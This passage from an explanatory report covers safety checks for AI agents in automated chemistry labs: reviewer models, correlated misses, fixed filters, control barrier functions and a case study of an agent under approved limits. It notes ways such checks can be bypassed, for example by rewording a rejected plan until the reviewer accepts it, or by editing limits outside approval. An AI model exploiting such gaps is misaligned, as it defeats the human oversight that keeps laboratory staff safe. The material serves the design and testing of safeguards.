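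| Recommend what to do in an incident | 52.7% | GPT-4o |
| Answer 865 questions from safety quizzes | 63.9% | GPT-4o |

GPT-4o scored 86.55% on one set of multiple-choice safety questions and 63.9% on another. The second set includes questions irrelevant to laboratory review, such as how often a lorry driver must check the tyres. The gap still shows how much a score depends on who wrote the questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy in reviewing a laboratory's own plans could differ from both scores.

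The incident task exposed a weakness that matters more for chemistry. When an answer called for a number, such as an evacuation distance or a waiting time, the models often left it out or gave one that was far too high. Surana and colleagues measured the error relative to the guidebook:

average relative error = average of |guidebook value − model's value| ÷ guidebook value

GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 2.0 times the guidebook distance, or 660 feet for a distance of 330 feet. An underestimate can be off by at most the full guidebook distance, which counts as 1, so an average of 2 must come from large overestimates. Overestimating an evacuation distance errs on the safe side. A reviewer that overestimates the heat of a reaction would likewise raise needless alarms, but one that overestimates the highest safe concentration would approve a dangerous mixture.

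Some reviewers work from pictures instead of text. *Chemist Eye* (2026) describes a model that watches an automated laboratory with three mobile robots, sounds warnings and messages the staff. It scored 88% on spotting possible hazards and 95% on deciding what to do. A camera can pick up things that no plan mentions, but the experiment may already be running by then.

GPT-4o and most of the other models in *ChEmREF* date from 2024, and the June 2025 edition of *LabSafety Bench* includes no models newer than that month. Models have since improved a great deal on most chemistry and reasoning tests, and current ones would very likely score higher on these two benchmarks as well. It is hard to guess how much higher they would score on hazard identification, where the older models' scores fell furthest below their exam results. A laboratory that plans to rely on a reviewer should test the exact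 model it will use, on plans like its own.

### When both models miss the same hazard

The usual argument for a second model is that it will catch hazards the first one missed. How often it does so depends on whether the two miss the same hazards. Suppose the proposer misses 10% of the hazards in the experiments it designs, and the reviewer, tested separately on the same hazards, also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both models will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the hazards.

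If the misses are correlated, the share is larger. For two miss rates a and b with correlation ρ,

share missed by both = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

With a and b both 0.1, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

| Correlation | Missed by both | Reviewer's miss rate on hazards the proposer missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
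| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column matters most in practice. The proposer avoids the hazards it recognizes, so those that reach the reviewer are mostly ones the proposer overlooked. At a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer that catches 90% of hazards on a general test catches only 45% of those that reach it.

Two models' misses can be this strongly correlated even if neither model influences the other. Suppose nine hazards in ten are well known, and each model misses 3% of them. The remaining tenth are obscure, and each model misses 73% of those. Each model then misses 10% overall, and even if their misses are independent within each group, both overlook the same hazard 5.4% of the time. Adding a third model of the same kind would lower this only to 3.9%, while three fully independent models would all miss the same hazard 0.1% of the time. The correlation requires only that the same hazards be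 hard for every model, which is likely when the models learned from much the same literature. Stuart's complaint that chemistry papers describe laboratory risks poorly applies to all of these models.

There is little direct evidence on shared misses. Zhou and colleagues found that some kinds of failure recur across the models they tested. In *ChEmREF*, every model struggled with the quizzes, and the models did better on instructional topics such as workplace safety than on technical ones such as chemical safety. Specialised training did not always help, since ChemLLM, which had further training on chemistry, scored 47.3% on the quizzes, the lowest of the six models. These results show that models find the same topics difficult, which makes correlated misses likely, but neither study gives a value for ρ. People can also share a model's misses, as when the chemists and the AI overlooked the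 same incompatible pair in Google and Molecule.one's 384 mixtures.

A laboratory can estimate the correlation between its proposer's and reviewer's misses by having both models judge a set of plans that chemists know to be hazardous. The set might contain 200 plans, including sodium hydride in warm DMF and strong oxidants in DMSO. If each model misses 20 and the misses are independent, about two plans should get past both. If 11 do, the correlation is 0.5. Choosing a reviewer from a different company probably lowers the correlation, and asking the proposer to check its own plans probably gives the highest.

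### Marking its own kind of work

A reviewer also has to judge text that resembles its own. EvaluatorGPT, the grader that ChemCrow's developers stopped trusting, was GPT-4 and favoured answers from GPT-4 alone over ChemCrow's. It may have done so because the answers were fluent or because they resembled its own writing. Either bias would be a problem in a safety reviewer, because a dangerous plan can also be fluent and familiar.

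The emergency-response scores also come from a language model's grading. Surana and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo mark each recommendation as incorrect, partly correct or perfect against the guidebook. GPT-4o, from the same company, scored 52.7%, ahead of the medical model Med42 at 50.8% and Llama-3.1 at 50.7%. A slight preference for a related model's style would be enough to produce that two-point lead. On a second measure, which compares the meaning of two texts without asking a model to grade them, Med42 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, 80.5 to 80.2.

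The two measures disagreed far more about the model Phi-4. It scored 79.9 for similarity, almost level with the leaders, but the GPT-4-Turbo grader gave it 25.2%, the lowest score of all. The grader may well have been right, because an answer can use nearly the same words as the guidebook and still be wrong on the one point that matters. But a laboratory that had seen only one of these scores would have reached a conclusion about Phi-4 that depended on which score it was. The team also had people assess some of the answers, and any laboratory using a reviewer model would have to do the same for its own plans.

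One simple precaution is to give the reviewer the experiment without the proposer's reasons for it. In the Crucible tests, the model that dismissed a correct suspicion as "speculative" did so in fluent prose, and a reviewer that reads such a passage may accept it. The reviewer still needs every fact about the procedure, including the order and speed of addition, or it will object to safe plans. Kumar and colleagues do not accept a fluent rationale as sufficient evidence that a model understands a reaction mechanism, and the reviewer's own explanation of why a mixture is harmless is likewise not sufficient evidence that it is.

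### What false alarms cost

Hazardous plans are usually a small minority, so even an accurate reviewer raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are hazardous. A reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 18 of them, along with 98 of the 980 harmless proposals. The chemist receives 116 alarms, and about one in six is real.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
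|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% |
| 70% | 90% | 14 | 6 | 98 | 13% |
| 45% | 90% | 9 | 11 | 98 | 8% |
| 60% | 99% | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% |

The second row uses the ceiling from the hazard-identification test, and the third is for the 90% reviewer with a correlation of 0.5. The last row is for a reviewer told to object only when it is sure. Its alarms are much more credible, but it misses four times as many hazards as the reviewer in the first row.

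A chemist who spends three minutes on each plan can read the 116 flagged plans in under six hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. But after dismissing five false alarms in a row, the chemist may also dismiss a sixth alarm that is real.

The software can send each rejected plan back to the proposer until the reviewer accepts it, but this works only if the proposer changes the chemistry. If the proposer changes only the wording, the reviewer may eventually accept the same dangerous experiment. A reviewer that misses a hazard 10% of the time, independently for each wording, has a 65% chance of accepting at least one of ten wordings. To prevent this, the software can compare the substances, amounts and temperatures in the new plan with those in the rejected one, and send any unchanged experiment to a person.

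The opposite arrangement is to review each plan three times and stop it if any review flags a problem. This cuts random misses from 10% to 0.1%, but false alarms rise from 98 to about 266, and hazards that the model overlooks every time are still missed.

### Reading, looking up and calculating

A reviewer that only reads depends on what it picked up in training. Giving it a database, a calculator or both changes which hazards it can detect:

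| Hazard in the plan | Reads only | Searches databases | Runs calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reaction, 1.0 M at 60 °C | May remark that it is warm and concentrated | Finds the heat of reaction only if someone recorded it | Gets 143 °C, given the right heat of reaction |
| Sodium hydride in warm DMF | Probably recalls the published warnings | Finds the accident reports if it looks up the pair | T + 83c ≤ 153 allows it |
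| Sodium borohydride as powder, not pellets | May recall that powder reacts faster | Finds one entry for both forms | Gets the same total heat for both |
| New product with no record | May recognize an unstable group | Finds nothing | Could estimate the heat of decomposition |

Databases help most when a model has to match a substance to its name. In *ChEmREF*, the six models averaged 91.7% when translating between systematic notations, such as a formula and a structure code, but only 60.5% when the translation involved a common name, which is what people write in procedures and on bottles. A reviewer that misidentifies a substance will assess the wrong hazard, and a lookup tool matches names to substances far more reliably than a model's memory does.

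Retrieved text does not always improve the result. When the AutoLabs team let their system consult earlier validated procedures, nearly all the experiments improved in one configuration, but the results got worse in another, according to R&D World. A reviewer might similarly be reassured by the 600 or so published procedures that use sodium hydride in DMF, even though the combination is hazardous. It should search records of accidents, such as *Bretherick's Handbook* or the Chemical Safety Library, before it searches published procedures.

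Once the heat of reaction is known, a fixed program can do the calculation in the first row and will give the same answer every time. A language-model reviewer can help by recognizing that a plan needs the calculation, much as an agent chooses among ChemCrow's tools.

### How much authority a reviewer should have

Reviewers are most useful for plans that programs handle badly. A filter whose parser reads only the first of two temperatures can pass a plan that is unsafe in its second stage, whereas a reviewer reads the whole plan. A reviewer can also flag a gas, a dry residue or an impurity that appears in no function, including for reagents that no chemist has yet listed. Even a reviewer that catches only 45% of hazards would nearly halve the number that reach the robot.

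Speed is the other attraction. Möller and colleagues cite the catalysis campaign of Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or 13 minutes each, while the language model took about one hour. But in the same campaign, the model made reasoning errors that produced no visible sign of trouble, and only human inspection caught them.

A reviewer can't give the same guarantee as a filter, because its miss rate is never zero and nobody knows it precisely for the hazards that matter. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, the laboratory would have to test it on about 300 hazardous plans and find that it caught them all, then repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model. The safest arrangement lets the reviewer stop a plan or ask a question but never overrule a fixed limit. Its mistakes can then waste time, but they can't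 send the robot anything the filter would have refused.

The reviewer's effect on people is harder to contain. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* warns that a model's "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust unsafe answers. Suppose a chemist who reads all 1,000 proposals catches 80% of the 20 hazards, or 16. If the chemist instead reads only the 116 plans that the 90% reviewer flags, the same 80% catch rate finds about 14. With more time for each plan, the chemist might catch 95% of the flagged hazards, or about 17, which is one more than before for about a ninth of the reading. But if the reviewer shares half its blind spots with the proposer and flags only nine hazards, the chemist can catch at most nine.

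## Automatic checks between the agent and the instruments

A shield is a fixed filter between the agent and the instruments. It returns the same result every time it checks a given plan, whereas a reviewer model may flag a hazard on one check and miss it on the next.

Several groups have built something close to a shield. Most of them wanted to stop the model from writing procedures that a robot couldn't carry out, so their software checks the form of a procedure more thoroughly than its chemistry.

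### Procedures written as programs

A chemist can follow an instruction such as "warm gently until the solid dissolves". A robot needs a vessel, a temperature and a time. The Chemical Description Language (XDL), from the University of Glasgow, is a formal language for such procedures. An XDL program lists the equipment and reagents, then gives each step as an action with named properties. For the invented reaction at 1.0 M and 60 °C, the steps might be:

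```
<Add vessel="V1" reagent="reactant A, 2 M" volume="10 mL"/>
<Add vessel="V1" reagent="reactant B, 2 M" volume="10 mL"/>
<HeatChill vessel="V1" temp="60 °C" time="2 h"/>
```

*Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) describes CLAIRify, a system that has a language model write programs in XDL and correct their errors. The model was a version of GPT-3 that could not write XDL unaided, so the prompt included a description of the language. A separate verifier then checked that the program followed the rules of XML (the general format XDL uses), that every action existed in XDL and had the required properties, and that the equipment and reagents were on the program's lists. If the verifier found errors, the software sent the model the program and a list of the errors, and asked for a correction. The loop ran at most ten times.

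On 108 published procedures for making organic compounds, CLAIRify produced 105 valid programs, while an older rule-based translator produced 92. The verifier flagged 642 errors in the process. The most common, with 306 cases, was a missing property, such as an addition with no amount. None of the six error types it counted covered numbers that were too high.

One of the verifier's checks limits the experiment itself. In a second set of 40 simple procedures with edible household chemicals, the team gave the model lists of the robot's equipment. The verifier caught 47 uses of unlisted items, and it could enforce a list of approved reagents in the same way.

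In a test of CLAIRify on ten procedures, telling the model only that its program was wrong fixed none of them. Sending the latest errors without the faulty program fixed three, and sending both fixed all ten. A shield that refuses an experiment should likewise return the experiment and the reason for refusing it. But the model then gets better at passing whatever the shield checks, and CLAIRify mostly checked grammar.

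One of the paper's examples of a good translation illustrates the problem. The original procedure calls for cooling a solution of m-CPBA, a strong oxidant, to 0 °C and adding a second solution drop by drop. Skreta and colleagues praise CLAIRify's program for preparing the two solutions in separate vessels. But the program chills the second vessel while it is still empty, instead of the one that holds the oxidant, and then transfers the second solution without specifying a rate. The program is valid XDL even though it omits the cooling of the oxidant and the slow addition, the two instructions that controlled the heat. With 0.8 millimoles of each reactant in 20 millilitres, little would have happened. The team never ran this set of procedures, and instead used its robot to make lemonade and change the colour of red cabbage juice.

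Skreta and colleagues also report that some programs reused a vessel without washing it and others gave "boiling point" as a temperature. They suggest adding a table of boiling points and other real-world limits to the verifier.

*Large language models for chemistry robotics* (Yoshikawa, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the system, which plans the robot's movements so that it does not spill liquids or hit equipment. The team points out that a plan with valid syntax is still "uncertified" for a particular robot and workspace. The robot arm poured salt with an average error of 8.8%. If it added 8.8% too much of a solid reactant to the invented mixture at 0.50 M and 40 °C, the worst-case temperature would be about 85 °C, which exceeds the 82 °C limit even though the written procedure was within it.

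### What the Chemputer software verifies

The Chemputer is a modular synthesis robot from Leroy Cronin's group in Glasgow. Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2026), in *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, describe software that reads a published paper, extracts its procedures and has GPT-4o translate them into XDL. Each program then goes through three checks:

- A parser looks for errors of syntax, badly defined units, and missing equipment or reagents.
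- A second language-model agent compares the program with the published text and reports steps that are missing or out of order.
- A simulation runs the program on a model of the actual robot and catches settings, such as temperatures and stirring speeds, that the hardware does not allow.

The model had up to six attempts to pass all three checks. Out of 150 procedures, 149 became valid XDL and 142 passed every check. Pagel and colleagues also ran six procedures on robots, and five gave the product. The sixth failed both on the robot and when a chemist followed the published text closely, so the team classed it as not reproducible.

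Pagel and colleagues say that these checks help confirm that a robot can execute a program but do not guarantee that the program is complete or accurate. In one test, they removed the databases that normally help the model, including one of solvent boiling points. One program then passed every check although its temperature was too high for refluxing (boiling under a condenser) a methanol solution. Restoring the databases gave better programs overall, but the boiling points went into the model's prompt and not into the checks, so a bad temperature was less likely but could still pass.

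The software also has to guess whatever the published text leaves vague. It interpreted "dropwise" as a ten-minute transfer, and an instruction to lift a flask halfway out of its oil bath as a temperature drop from 65 to 50 °C. Pagel and colleagues consider such guesses chemically reasonable in most cases, which seems fair at the scale of a flask. But a ten-minute addition is safe only if the cooling can remove heat as fast as the reaction releases it. The invented reaction at 0.5 M releases 75 kilojoules per litre, or 125 watts per litre over ten minutes. That is 2.5 watts in a 20-millilitre flask and 1,250 watts in a ten-litre reactor.

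These programs start from reactions that somebody has already run. When an agent designs a new reaction, the second check has no published text to compare it with, so only the syntax and hardware checks remain.

### Strict forms for free conversation

Other groups put the check at the point where the model calls a tool. A schema is a formal description of a request that gives the name, type and permitted range of each field. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland and colleagues, 2026) proposes schema-gated workflows for science. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) summarizes the proposal as giving the language model "conversational authority", meaning that it interprets what the user wants, while validated schemas have "execution authority" over every action. The second paper's own system is stricter, because its model produces only a structured statement of the user's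 intent, ordinary code writes the workflow, and a person approves it before it runs.

Dos Reis and Dravid (2026) built an automatic check for electron microscopes, described in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*. A request to tilt the sample by 95°, for example, is outside the allowed range of −80° to 80°, so the software returns an error that names the field and doesn't send the request to the instrument. The check depends only on the number, so nothing else the model writes can change the result.

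Dos Reis and Dravid's tests also show the difference between a fixed check and a language model. All 120 tests of the software without a language model passed every time. Between 12 and 15 of the 15 tests with a language model passed, depending on the run. Every test used a simulator instead of a real microscope. They call the result "bounded execution", "not safety", and say it does not replace operator approval or hardware interlocks (switches that stop the equipment whatever the software does).

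*El Agente Gráfico* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A schema can establish that a workflow has the right structure, and a record of the run can show whether it followed the procedure, but judging whether the science is right takes domain knowledge and evidence.

For the invented reaction at 1.0 M and 60 °C, with a heater that goes up to 95 °C, the checks give these results:

| Check | Question | Result |
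|---|---|---|
| XDL verifier | Are the steps, vessels and reagents properly defined? | Passes |
| Hardware simulation | Can the heater reach 60 °C? | Passes |
| Schema with separate ranges | Is the temperature at most 95 °C and the concentration at most 2 M? | Passes |
| Hazard bound | Is T + 83c at most 82? | Fails, at 143 °C |

A laboratory could add the last row to a schema or an XDL verifier, but the XDL program above does not include the final concentration. The shield must calculate it from the 20 millimoles in 10 millilitres of each 2 M solution and the combined volume of 20 millilitres. It must repeat this after every step, because a later step may add more reagent or raise the temperature.

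A shield also can't check a variable that the language can't express. Pagel and colleagues suggest 26 additions to XDL, including control over how fast a step heats or cools. Until a program can state a heating rate, a shield can't check it against a limit.

### Safe-SDL and the region where a laboratory may operate

*Safe-SDL* (2026) calls the difference between a valid command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". It proposes closing this gap with a mathematical description of the permitted conditions, a controller that corrects commands during a run, and a fixed sequence of steps that every operation must follow.

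The first part defines the permitted region as

C = { x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m }

Here x is the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, stock levels and the positions of robots. Each function cᵢ expresses one limit and is zero or negative when the state satisfies it. For the invented reaction, two of them could be

c₁ = T + 83c − 82 and c₂ = T − 95

At 1.0 M and 60 °C, c₂ is −35, so the state is within the heater's limit. But c₁ is 61, so the state is outside C. The team calls C the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a car may drive itself.

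So far this is the chemist's `is_feasible` function in another notation. Unlike that function, the second part of the framework keeps checking after the reaction has started.

### Correcting a command as little as possible

Suppose a mixture must stay below 82 °C. Its safety margin is

h = 82 − T

The agent controls u, the rate in degrees per minute at which the equipment heats the mixture. A negative u means cooling. The reaction heats the mixture by a further q degrees per minute, so the temperature rises at q + u.

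A control barrier function is a margin like h, together with a rule about how fast it may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

With γ set to 0.1 per minute, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth of its current value each minute. The mixture can move quickly when it is far from the limit but must slow down as it gets close, and if the rule always holds, h never reaches zero. Because h falls as fast as the temperature rises, the rule becomes

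u ≤ 0.1 × (82 − T) − q

The controller then picks the permitted u closest to the agent's command, u_agent, by minimizing (u − u_agent)² subject to the rule. If u_agent already satisfies the rule, the controller leaves it unchanged.

For example, suppose the mixture is at 62 °C and the agent asks for heating at 5 degrees per minute:

| Self-heating, q | Highest permitted u | What the controller does |
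|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Heats at 2 degrees per minute |
| 1 | 1 | Heats at 1 degree per minute |
| 5 | −3 | Cools at 3 degrees per minute |
| 5, with a cooler that can manage only 2 | −3 | Has no command that satisfies the rule |

*Safe-SDL* writes the general case as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is how the system changes by itself (here, the self-heating q) and g is the effect of the command u. A margin h counts as a control barrier function only if, in every state of the safe region, the equipment has a command that satisfies the rule. In the last row, no command satisfies it, so 82 − T is not a valid barrier function for that reaction on that equipment. Even with the cooler at full power, the mixture would warm by 3 degrees per minute. If the reaction speeds up with temperature, as most do, the mixture would pass 82 °C within about four minutes.

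### What the guarantee needs

The mathematics is sound, and roboticists use the same method to prevent collisions. However, the method protects a reaction only if the laboratory knows q, can measure the temperature and can cool the reaction fast enough.

To predict q, the controller needs a kinetic model, which gives the reaction rate at each temperature and concentration. Chemists rarely have one for a new reaction. If the model puts q at 1 degree per minute when it is really 5, and the controller allows heating at 1 degree per minute, the mixture warms by 6 degrees per minute instead of the predicted 2. The controller could estimate q from the thermometer, but only after the mixture has started to heat itself.

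The thermometer may also be in the wrong place. Many heated blocks measure the temperature of the metal, not the liquid in each vial, and the two differ most when a reaction is giving off heat. Chemical measurements can mislead too. *Safe-SDL* recounts a case from the laboratory automation literature in which a synthesis produced a by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system continued with the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but every later check relied on a wrong record of what was in the vessel.

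A different choice of margin removes part of the problem. Let a be the concentration of reactant that has not yet reacted, and use the worst-case temperature instead of the current one:

h = 82 − T − 83a

As the reaction uses up reactant, T rises and 83a falls by the same amount, so the reaction itself does not change h. The rule becomes u ≤ 0.1 × (82 − T − 83a), which no longer contains q. The laboratory no longer needs a kinetic model or a powerful cooler, because turning off the heater always satisfies the rule. At 40 °C with 0.50 M unreacted, the margin is almost zero and the controller allows practically no heating. At the same temperature with 0.20 M left, the margin is about 25 degrees and the controller allows 2.5 degrees per minute.

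This margin still depends on the heat of reaction used to calculate the 83, and it assumes that nothing decomposes or gives off gas. The rule also requires a measurement of a, which takes minutes with a chromatograph. If a laboratory can't measure a, it can assume that none of the reactant has been used up. The rule then reduces to the limit on the starting mixture, T + 83c ≤ 82.

### A transaction with six phases

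The third part of *Safe-SDL* treats each physical operation like a bank transfer, which a database either completes or cancels as a whole. The protocol, called CRUTD, works as follows for the invented reaction:

1. Create: the agent requests a change, such as adding 10 millilitres of reactant B at 60 °C, and the software logs the request.
2. Read: the software reserves the vessel and heater so that no other process can use them, and records the current sensor readings.
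3. Undergo: a simulation of the laboratory, called a digital twin, runs the operation from start to finish, because a mixture can overheat on the way to a safe final temperature.
4. Test: the software checks the simulated run against the limits c₁, c₂ and so on, and confirms that h never falls below zero.
5. Do: the instruments carry out the operation, and the software aborts it if the readings depart too far from the simulation.
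6. Confirm: the software compares the final state with the intended one and releases the equipment.

If validation or execution fails, the system aborts, writes a log and performs what the paper calls "appropriate rollback". But a robot can't take reactant B back out of the mixture the way a database can undo a transfer. In chemistry, an abort has to mean moving to a state that a chemist has chosen beforehand, for example with the pump stopped and the cooling on.

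The simulation's accuracy also depends on its assumptions about the equipment. In the paper's main chemical example, an agent plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The digital twin predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command and suggests adding the catalyst more slowly. The agent then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this plan passes the check.

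This refusal led to a better plan, but the new plan has a weakness. A catalyst is not used up, and the reactants are all in the vessel from the start, so if the cooling failed, the first few drops could convert all of them even if the pump were stopped. Dripping in a reactant would limit the heat available at any moment, but dripping in a catalyst only slows the release of heat and leaves the worst-case temperature the same. A digital twin should therefore simulate each plan a second time with the cooling switched off.

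### What Safe-SDL demonstrates

The paper calls this example a "documented intervention", but it names no reaction, vessel or laboratory and reports no measured temperatures. According to a closing note, future versions will include "empirical deployment results", so the example is best read as an illustration of how the framework would work. The paper also lists incidents in automated laboratories, including AI-recommended conditions that overwhelmed the cooling, but gives no dates, places or numbers for them.

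The remaining evidence in *Safe-SDL* comes from other groups' systems. According to the paper, UniLabOS separates AI planning in the cloud from the software that runs the local instruments, and it keeps the digital inventory consistent with the materials on the bench. It checks an operation against resource limits and safety rules before carrying it out, then uses sensors to confirm the result. Osprey requires a person to approve a plan before any hardware moves. These systems support the general design, but *Safe-SDL* says that neither provides a unified safety theory covering limits, real-time control and transactions. The paper therefore offers no evidence that anyone has run the whole framework or that it has prevented an accident.

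Its proposal for giving an agent more freedom also needs more evidence than it suggests. Under this proposal, a system could move from constant human monitoring to working alone within set limits after a record without incidents, typically of "hundreds of successful operations". By the calculation used earlier for safe proposals, 300 runs without an incident show with 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below about 1% for runs like those 300.

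### When the data are missing

*Safe-SDL* acknowledges that new reactions may lack the data a digital twin needs. It suggests conservative assumptions about the heat they could release, and tighter operating limits until someone has measured them. A shield can apply this by treating a missing number as a failed check:

```
def is_feasible(params):
    rise = measured_rise.get(params["reaction"])
    if rise is None:
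        return False
    return params["T"] + rise * params["c"] <= 82
```

Here measured_rise is a table of temperature rises per mole per litre, with one entry for each reaction in this solvent. The function rejects an experiment if its reaction has no entry, and it should also reject one when a database fails to respond. The agent must not be able to edit the table, or it could fill a gap with its own guess. Each entry should record whether the figure came from a calorimeter, a handbook or an estimate, so the chemist can apply a larger margin to estimates.

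Refusing every reaction without data would stop most new chemistry, so a laboratory may want to allow first experiments under tighter limits. A chemist might assume that an unmeasured reaction releases 500 kJ per mole, which is more than most single steps in a synthesis release. In the usual solvent, this would heat the mixture by 278 °C for each mole per litre, so a mixture that starts at 25 °C could be no stronger than 0.20 M. If the volume is also limited to 100 microlitres, the whole reaction could release only 10 joules. The assumption covers heat from the intended reaction, not gas or poisonous products, so a person should still approve the substances. A larger run should require a calorimeter measurement, even after the small run.

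Data can also go missing during a run, for example if a thermometer fails. The shield should then stop adding reagents and turn off the heater, but usually keep the stirring and cooling on. Cutting all the power would be a mistake in many reactions, because unstirred reactants can settle into separate layers and then react all at once when someone restarts the motor.

Every refusal holds up an experiment, and *Safe-SDL* suggests measuring how many safe operations the software blocks and what share of the intended experiments it can run safely. Recording the reason for each refusal would also be useful. If 40 of an agent's last 100 proposals were refused because the same heat of reaction was missing, the chemist would know that one calorimeter measurement would let the software decide all 40.

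## The Toronto oxidant screen: an agent working within approved limits

In November 2026 a group at the University of Toronto published a log of this kind from a real instrument, with a reason for each request the software rejected. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a campaign in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed a set of small reactions and later chose the order in which to measure them. People did all the mixing, and the reactions had finished before any of the agent's limits took effect. Those limits governed an analytical instrument, and the safety of the chemistry depended on other things.

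### Six oxidants at four strengths

The reaction joins two molecules of p-toluidine, a simple amine, into 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene, a compound in the same family as many dyes. It needs an oxidant, but some oxidants barely react with p-toluidine and others turn it into something else, so the amount of p-toluidine consumed is a poor measure of success.

The agent designed the screen using the target reaction and the oxidants the laboratory already had. It proposed six systems: hydrogen peroxide, Oxone (a solid oxidant related to peroxide), ammonium persulfate, potassium permanganate, and bleach with either TEMPO or the closely related TEMPOL. It included each at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 equivalents (molecules of oxidant per molecule of p-toluidine). With four controls, the screen had 28 wells. Experimental chemists reviewed the design, but the paper doesn't report whether they changed anything or looked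 for hazards.

People then filled the wells by hand. Each well received 0.1 millilitres of a 20-millimolar p-toluidine solution in acetonitrile, plus oxidant solution and water to bring the total to 0.2 millilitres. They sealed the plate, shook it for 16 hours, and added sodium thiosulfate to destroy any leftover oxidant. After filtering the samples, they loaded them into an LC–MS instrument, which separates a mixture by liquid chromatography and then measures the masses of the molecules in each part.

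### What the researcher approves

Before a campaign, the agent drafts its limits, and a researcher approves or rejects them on a card in a shared online workspace. The card lists the objective (here, finding the well with the most product), the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume of each injection, the maximum number of injections and the wells the agent may use. Once the researcher accepts the limits, the agent can work without further approval, and the software compares every request with the approved values.

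People also control a switch labelled "Agent execution", which allows or forbids the agent to act, and an emergency stop, which overrides both the switch and the approval. The agent cannot approve its own campaign, delete records or alter the history of its tool calls.

When the agent asks to measure a well, the request passes through four stages of ordinary software:

1. A program on the laboratory's server checks the request against the emergency stop, the execution switch, the approved limits and the rules for the instrument method.
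2. The database service confirms that the sample exists and that the researcher has access to its project, then opens a measurement record.
3. A program on the instrument's own computer claims the instrument, so that no other job can interfere. It also checks the method against a separate list and looks at the queue and the state of the machine.
4. After submission, the software polls the instrument to catch a failed launch. The instrument's own safety interlocks still apply.

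If a request fails a check, the agent receives an error message. The checks act as a shield, in the sense used for reaction filters, because the agent can reach the instrument only through them. Two computers each check the method, but the limits on wells and budget depend on the first stage and the campaign record it reads.

### Twelve refusals in 465 tool calls

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main workspace during the physical campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12:

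| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Same call repeated | 3 | A runaway loop of submissions |
| Well already in the queue | 3 | Spending the budget twice on one well |
| Campaign already exists | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
| Another job held the instrument | 2 | Two jobs competing for the machine |
| Execution switch off | 1 | An injection before the researcher allowed it |
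| Queue full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs |

The first stage stopped nine of these, and the instrument's computer stopped the other three. The agent responded sensibly, posting its request for the researcher to review when the execution switch was off and waiting when the queue was full.

None of the 12 requests named a forbidden well, used an unapproved method or exceeded the budget. That is good evidence about the agent's behaviour in this campaign, but little evidence about the three checks that most resemble a hazard bound, because they had nothing to reject. A laboratory can test such checks without a language model by deliberately sending them bad requests, much as dos Reis and Dravid tested their microscope software. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* acknowledges that the emergency stop also went unused.

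The campaign budget didn't cover all of the agent's use of the instrument either. The agent submitted 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and these did not count towards its limit. This is reasonable for measurements, since somebody has to try out the method. If each injection were a reaction, though, the campaign limit would not cover the first 11 reactions, and the hazard limits would have to apply to every run, inside or outside a campaign.

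### What the campaign found

The campaign itself used 20 injections, 16 on unmeasured wells and four on repeats. The agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results during the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes.

Of the 28 wells, 26 gave usable data. The agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. Permanganate produced far more product than any other oxidant, and its best well, at 4 equivalents, reached about 30% of the theoretical yield. The best wells for Oxone and the two bleach mixtures reached only 7% to 8% of that well's response. The bleach mixtures used up nearly all the p-toluidine, so an agent that ranked oxidants by p-toluidine consumption would have chosen badly.

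The team's checks supported these readings. Three organic chemists judged the agent's identification of the product consistent with the evidence, a sample of the real compound behaved the same way in the instrument, and separate analysis software also ranked permanganate far ahead of the other oxidants. However, each condition had only one well, and the permanganate results rose and fell as the loading increased (30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the best response), so the choice of oxidant is much more certain than the best amount to use.

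### The budget that changed outside the approval step

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without a second approval card.

The change did no harm, because a person wanted it and the campaign used exactly 20 injections, which was within the original limit. But the team considers it a limitation of the architecture that anyone who can write to that record can change a limit the approval step was meant to keep fixed.

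If the record held a hazard bound such as T + 83c ≤ 82, a researcher in a hurry could change the 82 to 100 in the same way, and the software would then check every request against the wrong number. Amendments are normal in research, so forbidding them would encourage workarounds. A better interface would require new approval for each amendment, show the old and new values side by side, and record who made the change and why. The old limit would stay in force until the researcher approved the new one.

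### Replaying the plate with smaller budgets

The researcher had asked for every well, so the physical campaign could not test whether the agent picks good wells when injections are scarce. The team therefore replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored measurement for each well the agent picked. They ran 23 simulated campaigns, with budgets from 1 to 28 injections and at most three runs at each budget.

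| Budget | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance that random picks include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 to 28 | 11 of 11 | 43% to 100% |

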